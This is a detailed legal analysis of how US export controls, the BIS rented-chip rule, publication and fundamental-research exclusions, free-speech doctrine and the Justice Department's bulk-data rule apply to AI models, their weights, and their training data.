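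Both powers let the government require a license for an export, but neither changes the definition of an export. To defend the order, Commerce would have to show that the models are items subject to the EAR and that letting someone use them counts as exporting or releasing them.

Commerce has a reasonable case that the models are controlled items. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown is more doubtful, because the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. It seems a better-drafted letter could have filled this gap, at least for the weights.

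The claim that using a model is an export is much weaker. It contradicts the published opinions, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it also contradicts what BIS wrote about release in 2016. The essay considers the government's most likely reply, that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access amounts to release. But people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from compiled software, which the EAR still exclude from the deemed-export rule. The distillation argument has some force, since a laboratory that collects millions of answers does obtain part of the model's ability. That would support limits on bulk querying by suspicious accounts, but it does little to justify requiring a license for a nurse in Toronto to ask Fable 5 about a spreadsheet.

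The geographic scope is also a problem, because the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries and Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to fears about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could argue that a user in a friendly country might pass the models' answers to a hostile one, but nearly every item BIS controls carries a similar risk, and BIS does not normally require a license for Canada because of it.

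Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that the government might be trying to control certain outputs. If a model tells a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself may be "technology", and the developer has undoubtedly released it to the user. This theory avoids the question of whether access is a release, and it is probably the best available argument for a narrower order. It does not fit the letter well, because Lutnick named the models but no outputs or controlled tools. A ban on all use also covers future answers, most of which would be harmless.

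The government can restrict a service if the statute allows it. Treasury's Russia sanctions, for example, bar certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Lutnick did not invoke and which exempts "informational materials" from this kind of control.

#### Item, service or person

Lutnick wrote the order as a control on an item, but Anthropic never sends that item to ordinary customers. For them, the order restricted a service, and nationality determined who needed a license. The legal trouble comes mostly from Commerce using a law about transferring things to restrict a service that transfers no controlled item.

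As applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights, the order was a fairly conventional deemed-export control and probably lawful, if the weights count as technology. But this part of the order also made the least sense as policy because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, it could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Critics objected to the procedure as well as the law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter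 to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other models with the same abilities remained unrestricted, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House that "is informed" letters need no formal sign-off from other departments. His answer fits the military-intelligence provision, but it does not obviously answer the members' point, which concerned the other power Lutnick had cited.

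On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the order a week later, which makes a ruling on the main question less likely.

#### Release and conditions

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 he turned it into something close to a list of approved customers by removing the license requirement for Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios'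 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On the same day, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Only a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI had shared with the government, could use it. There was no public sign of a formal order.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests.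 It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The undertakings cover future models as well as the two that Lutnick had restricted, and other developers will have noticed. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. When a House member asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat makes the arrangement less voluntary than its terms suggest, but the threat depends on a legal theory that no court has approved.

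### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The government took a different and legally safer route for rented computing. In the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS required a license to export, reexport or transfer a chip when the party doing so knows that a data center will use it to provide a significant volume of computing to certain customers. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The route is safer because nobody seriously disputes that BIS can control the chips themselves.

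The customers are companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The rule applies to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, wherever the data center is. BIS decides applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. The EAR count a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer. An operator in Johor that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks therefore needs a license if it later signs up a large Chinese customer, even though no chip moves. Morrison Foerster notes that the operator needs the license even if it took no part in the original export. Operators also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts.

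#### How many chips

BIS sets the line at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

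A data center reaches the threshold when it gives Chinese customers access to about 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The figure is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same computing speed.

Running nonstop at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a fairly typical rate for large training runs, 758 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old entry for model weights. A customer just under the line can therefore easily fine-tune existing models and can train mid-sized ones, but it cannot train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

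Customers could try to get around a threshold like this by splitting an order among several sites. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that an operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites and use them for five separate projects or to serve five groups of users. Training one large model across the sites would require fast connections, which might well make them linked.

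#### What the operator has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), this includes awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts, so choosing not to ask who owns a customer does not protect an exporter. BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for indirect ownership by persons in the listed states.

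An exporter who asks and receives a convincing false answer probably does not have knowledge. BIS addressed part of this risk by requiring a license for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, Commerce might restrict imports from their countries or lower their status in the export control system.

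"Commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt because BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because online shops and social media companies use a great many chips for recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to know what its customer is running. Many cloud operators avoid looking at customers' workloads, partly for privacy reasons, and the exemption gives them a reason to look.

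#### The deadline and the objections

Data centers that already provided Chinese customers with computing above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more American chips. BIS is accepting comments until January 19.

Many of these operators had relied on BIS's published opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of their earlier deployments "contestable". Operators facing punishment for past rentals would presumably object that the opinions allowed them.

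BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", as quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS will have to interpret and enforce definitions that others drafted, though outside authorship does not make the rule invalid. On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

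#### What the rule leaves alone

Wiley thinks BIS has materially narrowed its old position on remote computing but not abandoned it. Chips inside the United States are probably the largest remaining exception. A chip in Virginia has never been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents it does not seem to trigger the rule. BIS may have worried less about these rentals because it can reach American operators in other ways, such as an "is informed" letter. Such a letter would raise the same question as the one to Anthropic.

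The BIS rule also doesn't stop a customer from taking home the weights it has trained if the operator gets a license or the customer stays below the threshold. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, no entry on the control list does either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had shown earlier in the year that it could write conditions on weights. Since January 2026 it has considered licenses to sell H200-class chips to China, and it requires applicants to list their remote users in China and several other countries. According to the law firm Fenwick, exporters must also verify that recipients and their cloud customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed to BIS, or give prohibited users remote access to the resulting model. BIS could put similar terms into individual licenses under the November rule, though it would have the usual difficulty detecting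 breaches.

### Three hard cases

Under the published opinions, when a programmer in Shanghai sends prompts to a closed model on a US server, the model's developer exports nothing unless an answer contains controlled technology, such as the detailed design of a listed item. It is unclear how a developer would reliably detect such an answer among millions. Many US developers block users in China anyway as a matter of company policy.

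The position is less clear if the developer runs the model in Singapore. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS mentioned running models as well as training them. One programmer uses a tiny fraction of a chip, but a large Chinese company whose employees kept 800 H100s busy with prompts might count as having indirect access to all of them. The data center would then need a license. BIS will probably have to clarify this.

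An engineer in San Francisco, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, helps train a closed model and handles its weights every day. If the weights count as technology, each release to the engineer is a deemed export to China. Weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, so the employer generally needs no license unless the engineer has ties to a blacklisted organization or the employer knows of a prohibited use. The deemed-export rule stops applying if the engineer becomes a permanent resident. On the usual reading, a Chinese colleague who only types questions into the finished model has received no technology.

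Under the June order, both of them would have needed a license. The June 26 letter covered only Mythos 5, so for the last four days of the order, an Anthropic engineer without US citizenship or a green card could again work on that version of the model but, at least on paper, not on the other.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where the engineers planned to train a model and take it home.

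The data, computing and model weights each crossed a border or changed hands, and US law restricted none of them at the time. The data was Chinese and went from China to Malaysia. The computing was rented, which the 2009 opinion left uncontrolled. BIS never enforced the entry for model weights.

If each server held eight H100s, 300 servers would come to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold. Today the data center operator would need a license to rent them out if it knew that its customer had a Chinese parent. The engineers would need no US license to bring in the data or carry out the weights. If their employer rented only 94 servers in a data center that already had the chips, the whole trip would still be legal under the rule without a license.

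## Published work and basic research: what the rules leave free

The EAR do not apply to published material, so a US developer may post weights online that it would need a license to send to a blacklisted company. The EAR also exclude fundamental research, and most AI safety work relies on at least one of these exclusions.

### What counts as published

BIS defines both exclusions in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways to do this include posting it on an open website, offering it through a subscription that anyone can buy, placing a copy in a public library, or distributing it without limit at an open conference.

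Some material counts as published before the public sees it. An author may send a manuscript, an algorithm or a "computer-readable dataset" to co-authors, journal editors, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a draft to a reviewer in Beijing. BIS does not name weights among its examples, but its list ends with "some other representation of knowledge", which is broad enough to cover weights.

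The condition about further dissemination matters a great deal for safety projects. If a laboratory lets approved researchers download a model after they promise not to pass it on, it has not published the model, even if hundreds of people end up with the file. A license that only forbids certain uses, such as weapons work, is probably compatible with publication, since anyone may still share the file.

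BIS did not specify who must do the publishing. If a thief posted stolen weights on a public forum, a literal reader could conclude that the EAR no longer applied to the weights. A court might reject that conclusion, but with the weights already public, a license requirement would protect very little.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" because the exclusion covers widely disseminated software. This seems wrong as a description of Fable 5, because the public could use the model but could not obtain a copy. The argument works better as a reply to the government's theory. If letting someone use a model amounts to transferring it, then opening the service to almost anyone who signs up comes close to publishing it.

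BIS has made two exceptions to the rule that published material falls outside the EAR. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions, and the controls cover encryption source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. Files for making a gun also stay under the EAR if they are on the internet and ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception is the nearest thing in the EAR to a rule on open weights, because BIS wrote it for a file that matters because of what a machine does with it. BIS could try to amend the regulation to add a similar paragraph on weights. The main obstacles would be the informational-materials exemption and the First Amendment.

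### Fundamental research

The exclusion for fundamental research covers technology and software as soon as they arise from such research, even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with their colleagues, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition does not mention universities, so a company's research can qualify.

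This lets a research group discuss unfinished work with a foreign student without worrying about deemed exports. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. In another answer, BIS confirms that the Entity List's licensing requirements do not apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American team could therefore study model deception with a Chinese university on the Entity List, as long as it sent the university nothing subject to the EAR.

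Several things can end the exclusion:

- **A sponsor's veto.** A sponsor may review a paper solely to protect patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay, or solely to check that the paper does not reveal proprietary information it gave the researchers. If it can block publication for other reasons, the researchers are not free to publish.
- **Limits on who may take part.** LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on the team. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*, a guide for its own researchers, also lists restrictions on access or participation. A laboratory that bars Chinese citizens from a project as a precaution may thus lose the exclusion that would have made the precaution unnecessary.
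- **A decision to keep the results.** Once a researcher or company decides to hold a result as proprietary, the EAR can apply to it.
- **Controlled inputs.** The exclusion covers what comes out of the research. It does not cover controlled technology that someone hands over so that the research can take place.

Results regain the exclusion if a sponsor's restrictions expire or the sponsor removes them. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to the US government for review keep the exclusion if they then release it in line with that review. This is useful for anyone unsure whether a paper on, say, biological misuse reveals too much.

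The usual difficulty for company laboratories is the company's power to veto publication. Many AI developers review employees' papers for commercial as well as security reasons and sometimes refuse permission to publish. Until the company clears a paper, its authors probably cannot rely on the fundamental-research exclusion. Once they submit or post it, they can rely on the exclusion for published material.

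Work that loses an exclusion becomes subject to the EAR, but most of it then falls into EAR99, where exporters need a license only for certain recipients and purposes. Even when work remains excluded, BIS separately regulates what US persons do to support foreign weapons programs and some military-intelligence services. An American who coached a foreign weapons laboratory using only published papers could therefore still break the law.

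### Informational materials

The emergency-powers statute behind the Data Security Program and the outbound investment rule has its own protection for information. Congress added it in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, as a federal appeals court recounts in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc*. The U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". This covers commercial and free material in any format, and the listed examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds. A separate clause protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

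Read broadly, these words cover both a file of model weights and a database of medical records, so the exemption matters a great deal for rules built on this statute. In 2020, two federal district courts relied on it when they blocked parts of an emergency-powers ban on TikTok. The government has responded by reading the exemption narrowly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the version in Treasury's sanctions rules covers only preexisting materials, so a model trained to a foreign customer's order would not qualify. In the Data Security Program, the Justice Department limits the exemption to expressive material and leaves out technical or functional data. A company that wanted to sell Americans' health records to a Chinese buyer would have to persuade a court that the department had no right to narrow the broad exemption Congress wrote.

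The position is more complicated for export controls, which BIS now bases mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than on emergency powers. That act also bars BIS from restricting exports that the emergency-powers exemptions protect. The informational-materials exemption excludes exports restricted under an older export control law, but in 2018 Congress repealed the sections it cites without correcting the reference.

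A developer could argue that the exception now covers almost nothing and that BIS therefore cannot control weights at all. But the same argument would free jet engine blueprints, which are also information. Congress plainly meant BIS to control technology, so a court would probably look for a reading that avoids this result. The argument is stronger for open weights, which are much more like a publication than a blueprint kept in a company safe is.

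### The free-speech argument

The constitutional argument against requiring a license to publish model weights is that computer code is speech and weights are a kind of code, so the requirement is a prior restraint. Under a prior restraint, the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts very rarely allow this.

The claim that code is speech comes mainly from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The State Department told him he needed a license to "export" either, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. He sued, and after the government moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, he challenged the EAR as well.

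In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code can also direct a computer, but the court refused to accept that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" should cancel its protection as speech. The court also rejected the argument that a rule limited to exports burdens speech less, since the rule covered posting on the internet.

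The majority then found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications referred to the president had no deadline for a decision, and rejected applicants could not go to court. It stressed that its holding was narrow. It wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs.

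The main reply to this argument is Judge Nelson's dissent. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain their ideas, but argued that most people who receive encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages, not read it. He therefore treated exporting it as closer to handing over a tool than to speaking.

This reply is stronger for weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, because nobody debates individual parameters and the numbers serve to instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code and say the Ninth Circuit denied it protection, but the court left that question open.

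Weights may sometimes be speech. A model with two weights attached to named inputs, such as a formula that predicts blood pressure from age and salt intake, is an equation that anyone can read. Larger models are harder to read, but there is no particular size at which they become unreadable. The majority in *Bernstein* also considered how people in the field used code, not only whether a layperson could follow it. AI researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings, much as cryptographers publish code. EFF, the digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues more broadly that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. That claim is harder to defend for a commercial model that people mostly use for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

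Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to license their release. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publishing particular research from a licensing scheme for model releases. To ban publication, the government would have to show that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The one success they know of for a similar argument came in 1979, when a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. They think a licensing scheme could survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and put the burden of proof on the government. They add that the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech that helps terrorist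 groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

The existing export system would do badly on those criteria. BIS decides on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, and Congress has exempted its decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. A statute written for the purpose would be much more likely to meet the criteria than a new paragraph in the EAR.

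Case law on publishing code is limited. The *Bernstein* opinion is no longer a precedent, because the full court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its encryption rules soon afterwards, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Two other appeals courts have held that code can be protected speech, but they allow the government to regulate what the code does. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the record when it claims that courts have consistently applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, to restraints on publishing code. Judges have upheld limits on software for unlocking DVDs and on the export of nuclear reactor simulations. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, and no court appears to have ruled on weights.

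The exclusions for published work and basic research had little effect on ECCN 4E091, because BIS left open weights uncontrolled and required licenses only for private transfers, such as a developer's sale of a weights file to one bank, which are not publication.

### Six pieces of safety research

Suppose that in December 2026 an American laboratory wants to send six items to a researcher at a Shanghai company that is not on any US blacklist. Treasury's outbound investment rule would not apply to any of them, because sending a file is not an investment. The rule could apply only if the laboratory received something like a stake in the company in return or contributed the file to a joint venture with it.

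In the table, "free" means the regime does not apply to the item. "Controlled" means it does, though the laboratory may not need a license for this recipient.

| Item | Export controls | Data Security Program | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability paper | Free | Free | Whether the authors are free to publish it |
| Unpublished report on a closed model's failures | Unclear | Free, unless it includes users' records | Whether it contains know-how for developing or using the model |
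| Dataset of harmful prompts and answers | Free if anyone may download and share it; otherwise probably controlled | Unclear | The terms of access, and whether real users wrote the prompts |
| Test set of hazardous biology questions | Controlled if unpublished | Free | Whether the answers contain unpublished methods for making a listed pathogen |
| Small model trained to misbehave | Free if the laboratory intends to publish it | Free | Whether it was free to publish, and whose model it started from |
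| Safety classifier's weights | Controlled if kept secret | Probably free | Whether the developer has released them |

An interpretability paper, which explains how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, is the easiest case. It stays free of the controls even if its examples come from a closed model, provided the company allows the findings to be published.

The failure report is harder because neither exclusion applies. The laboratory wrote it for internal use and does not plan to release it. But the EAR control only information that counts as technology, roughly what someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A table showing that a model gave false answers in 8 percent of tests is probably not technology, but an appendix on the training changes that reduced the figure to 2 percent probably is. Even so, the appendix would normally be EAR99, and the laboratory could send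 it to Shanghai unless it knew of a prohibited use. A report with working code for breaking into computers would need closer review, since the control list has an entry on technology for intrusion software.

If the laboratory posts its set of harmful prompts for everyone, the set is not subject to the EAR. If, as a precaution, it gives access only to vetted researchers who promise not to share the set, it has not published it, and any answers that contain technical know-how are subject to the EAR. The Justice Department's rule concerns personal data, such as users' illnesses or bank details, which may appear in prompts from real conversations but not in prompts that employees invented. If the set has enough of this data to exceed the department's thresholds, a paid license to a Chinese company could be illegal, while an unpaid exchange between researchers would probably fall outside the rule.

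The biology test set is the item most likely to need a license. Developers use such tests to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and they keep the answers secret partly because a model trained on them would score well without being any more dangerous. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins. Questions based on textbooks and published papers are probably free of these controls, even if nobody has collected them before. An expert's unpublished notes on solving a difficult production step may well be covered, and the laboratory would then need a license to export them to many destinations.

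Under the exclusion for published material, the laboratory could put unclassified notes online for the whole world without a license but might need one to send them privately to a trusted tester abroad, even though publication would be much more dangerous. A laboratory that knew its material would reach a weapons program could still be liable for its own conduct.

Researchers train small models to lie or hide a harmful behavior so that they can test whether their methods detect it. A university that builds such a model from open weights and intends to release it can share it with foreign colleagues from the start. If a company instead lends the university a closed model, that model remains subject to the EAR, and the company will probably restrict publication of the altered version. Models built for these tests may have the strongest claim of any weights to count as speech, since researchers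 publish them as evidence for a scientific argument.

Developers of safety classifiers, such as the one Anthropic trained in June, often keep the weights secret because an attacker could use them to search offline for requests that get past the screening. That secrecy brings the weights under the EAR, almost certainly as EAR99, so the laboratory could send them to the Shanghai company without a license. The Justice Department's rule probably does not apply, even if the developer trained the classifier on real users' messages, as long as no one can recover the messages from the weights.

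## Training and fine-tuning data under the bulk-data rule

The Justice Department's Data Security Program applies to a training set only if the set contains enough records of certain kinds about Americans, and to a model only if someone can extract those records from it.

### Six kinds of data

The Department of Justice's (2025) final rule, codified as 28 CFR Part 202, regulates deals that give a country of concern, or a person tied to one, access to "bulk" sensitive personal data. The table lists the six categories of this data. Human 'omic data (large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and related molecules) is split in two because its parts have different thresholds.

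| Category | Bulk means more than | What a training set might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | DNA sequences, results of genetic tests |
| Other human 'omic data | 1,000 people | Broad surveys of a patient's proteins or RNA |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Face scans, voice prints |
| Precise geolocation data | 1,000 devices | Phone locations accurate to within 1,000 meters |
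| Personal health data | 10,000 people | Clinical notes, prescriptions, exercise logs |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | Card purchases, bank statements |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Names linked to Social Security numbers |

The department set these thresholds by order of magnitude, according to how sensitive it judged each kind of data to be, and conceded that it lacked the information to set them more precisely. A company counts everything it has given the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months, but not what other companies gave that party. If 50 US companies each gave one Chinese buyer genomic data on 99 people, the buyer would have data on nearly 5,000 people and no company would have exceeded the threshold. The department used this example to argue against raising the thresholds.

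When a data set mixes categories, the lowest threshold among them applies. The natural reading seems to be that 900 patients' medical records count as bulk data if they include a few genetic tests, though 900 medical records alone would be far below the threshold.

Personal identifiers count only in certain combinations. A list of names, email addresses and phone numbers is exempt because it links contact details only to one another. Adding each person's IP address makes the list subject to the rule. A chatbot service's logs could therefore be covered once they include more than 100,000 Americans, even if they contain no health or financial information.

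The rule applies to bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The department reasoned that someone who combines several anonymous data sets can often work out who is in them, and that a hostile government can learn useful things about a population without identifying anybody. Several commenters asked for an exception for data that meets recognized de-identification standards, and one argued that the studies the department cited did not prove that re-identification of truly anonymous data is a real risk. The department refused, partly because it was already allowing some deals to go ahead with well-protected data.

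The rule applies to government-related data in any amount. This category includes precise locations inside listed sensitive sites, such as military bases, and sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government employees or contractors. Whether personal data falls into this category depends on how the seller describes it, not on what it contains. A fine-tuning set built from 500 patients' records is normally too small for the rule, but it would be covered if the seller advertised it as the records of active-duty soldiers.

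### Recipients

Besides those who meet the 50 percent ownership or main residence test, covered persons include foreign companies that are organized in a country of concern or have their main place of business there, and foreign individuals who work for such a country's government or for a covered company. Indirect ownership through a chain of companies counts toward the 50 percent test, and the Attorney General can designate anyone else by name.

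Unlike export controls, the bulk-data rule does not restrict people on the basis of nationality alone. A Chinese citizen in Houston is a US person under the rule and may work on the same medical data sets as an American colleague. A Chinese citizen who lives in Lyon and works for a French company is not a covered person, but a French citizen in Lyon becomes one by taking a job with a company headquartered in Shenzhen. For an AI laboratory with a multinational staff, this is much easier to comply with than the deemed-export rule.

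A US subsidiary of a Chinese company is also a US person unless the Attorney General designates it. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers to common questions, explains that the rule generally does not regulate deals between US persons. The rule therefore does not stop an American hospital from selling records to a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary would break the rule if it sold the records on to its parent, and the hospital and subsidiary would both break it if they had arranged their deal to get around the ban.

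### Prohibited and restricted deals

The rule bans data brokerage with covered persons outright. Data brokerage includes selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial transfers, even by a company whose main business is something else. A transfer counts only if the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned.

Vendor, employment and investment agreements are restricted rather than prohibited. A US company may hire an engineer in Shanghai or store data with a Chinese cloud provider if it meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These include basic security policies, controls on the systems that hold the data and measures applied to the data itself, such as masking, encryption or denying access. Encryption is not enough without proper control of the keys. The company also has to vet its partners,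 keep records and commission an annual audit. Even if it meets these requirements, a US person may not give a covered person bulk 'omic data under any of the four kinds of agreement.

Suppose a US developer wants to pay a firm in Chengdu to annotate 15,000 Americans' clinical notes for a fine-tuning set. This is a vendor agreement, so the developer can go ahead if it masks the notes well enough to meet the CISA requirements. If the annotators have to see the original notes, the requirements amount to a ban. The Department of Justice acknowledged that this would happen in some cases but expected them to be relatively rare. Such cases may be more common in AI development, where companies often hire people specifically to read the data.

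The rule does not cover gifts. In one example, an American researcher shares bulk 'omic data with a co-author in a country of concern and no money changes hands, so the rule does not apply. In another, the transfer is prohibited because a university in such a country gives the researcher a grant on condition that it receives the data. The department thought the mere prospect of co-authoring a paper would generally not count as payment.

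The rule's eleven exemptions include those for federally funded work, financial services, routine administration within a corporate group, drug approvals, certain clinical trials, and the informational materials discussed in the previous section. None is for AI development. In one of the department's examples, a US company sends customers' financial data to its subsidiary in a country of concern to build a software tool, and the corporate-group exemption does not apply.

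Under the emergency-powers statute, a civil penalty can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The main prohibitions apply only to people who act "knowingly", which includes those who reasonably should have known what they were doing.

### AI in the department's examples

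The rule comes with many worked examples, some of which concern AI. Three of them are about data on its way into a model:

- A US company collects the precise locations of its self-driving cars and sells or licenses the data to its parent in a country of concern, to help develop AI. The rule prohibits this.
- A US company scrapes public photos from social media, derives face scans from them and stores the scans to train facial-recognition software. It hires a project manager for the database who lives in a country of concern. The job is a restricted transaction.
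- A US financial company hires a data scientist who lives in a country of concern and is developing an AI assistant. The job comes with administrator rights to download customers' financial data in bulk, beyond what the company's ordinary services require. This is also restricted.

The face-scan example matters to anyone who trains on web data. The department treated the scans as covered even though the photos were public and the rule excludes data that is lawfully available in widely distributed media. The reason was apparently that the scans were new data the company had made from the photos, and were not themselves public.

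Two other examples deal with a finished model. In one, a US subsidiary of a company headquartered in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk personal data. The chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on when users query it, although this is not its main commercial use. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is prohibited data brokerage because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to obtain the data. Nobody receives the weights, so API access alone can be enough to break the rule. The example was unchanged in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), when checked in February 2026.

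The other example involves an online gambling company whose algorithm identifies impulsive users for targeted advertising. The company trained the algorithm on bulk personal identifiers, and the algorithm may reveal them. A US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern knows this, licenses the algorithm to extract the identifiers, and shares it with its parent. The rule prohibits this as evasion.

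One commenter worried that the draft gambling example would cover any advertising model trained on personal data. The Department of Justice agreed that the "core question" was whether the model could reveal its training data, and rewrote the example. It also deleted the words "contained in the algorithm" after another commenter objected that the algorithm did not contain the data. It added that access to an algorithm trained on bulk personal data is not by itself access to the data.

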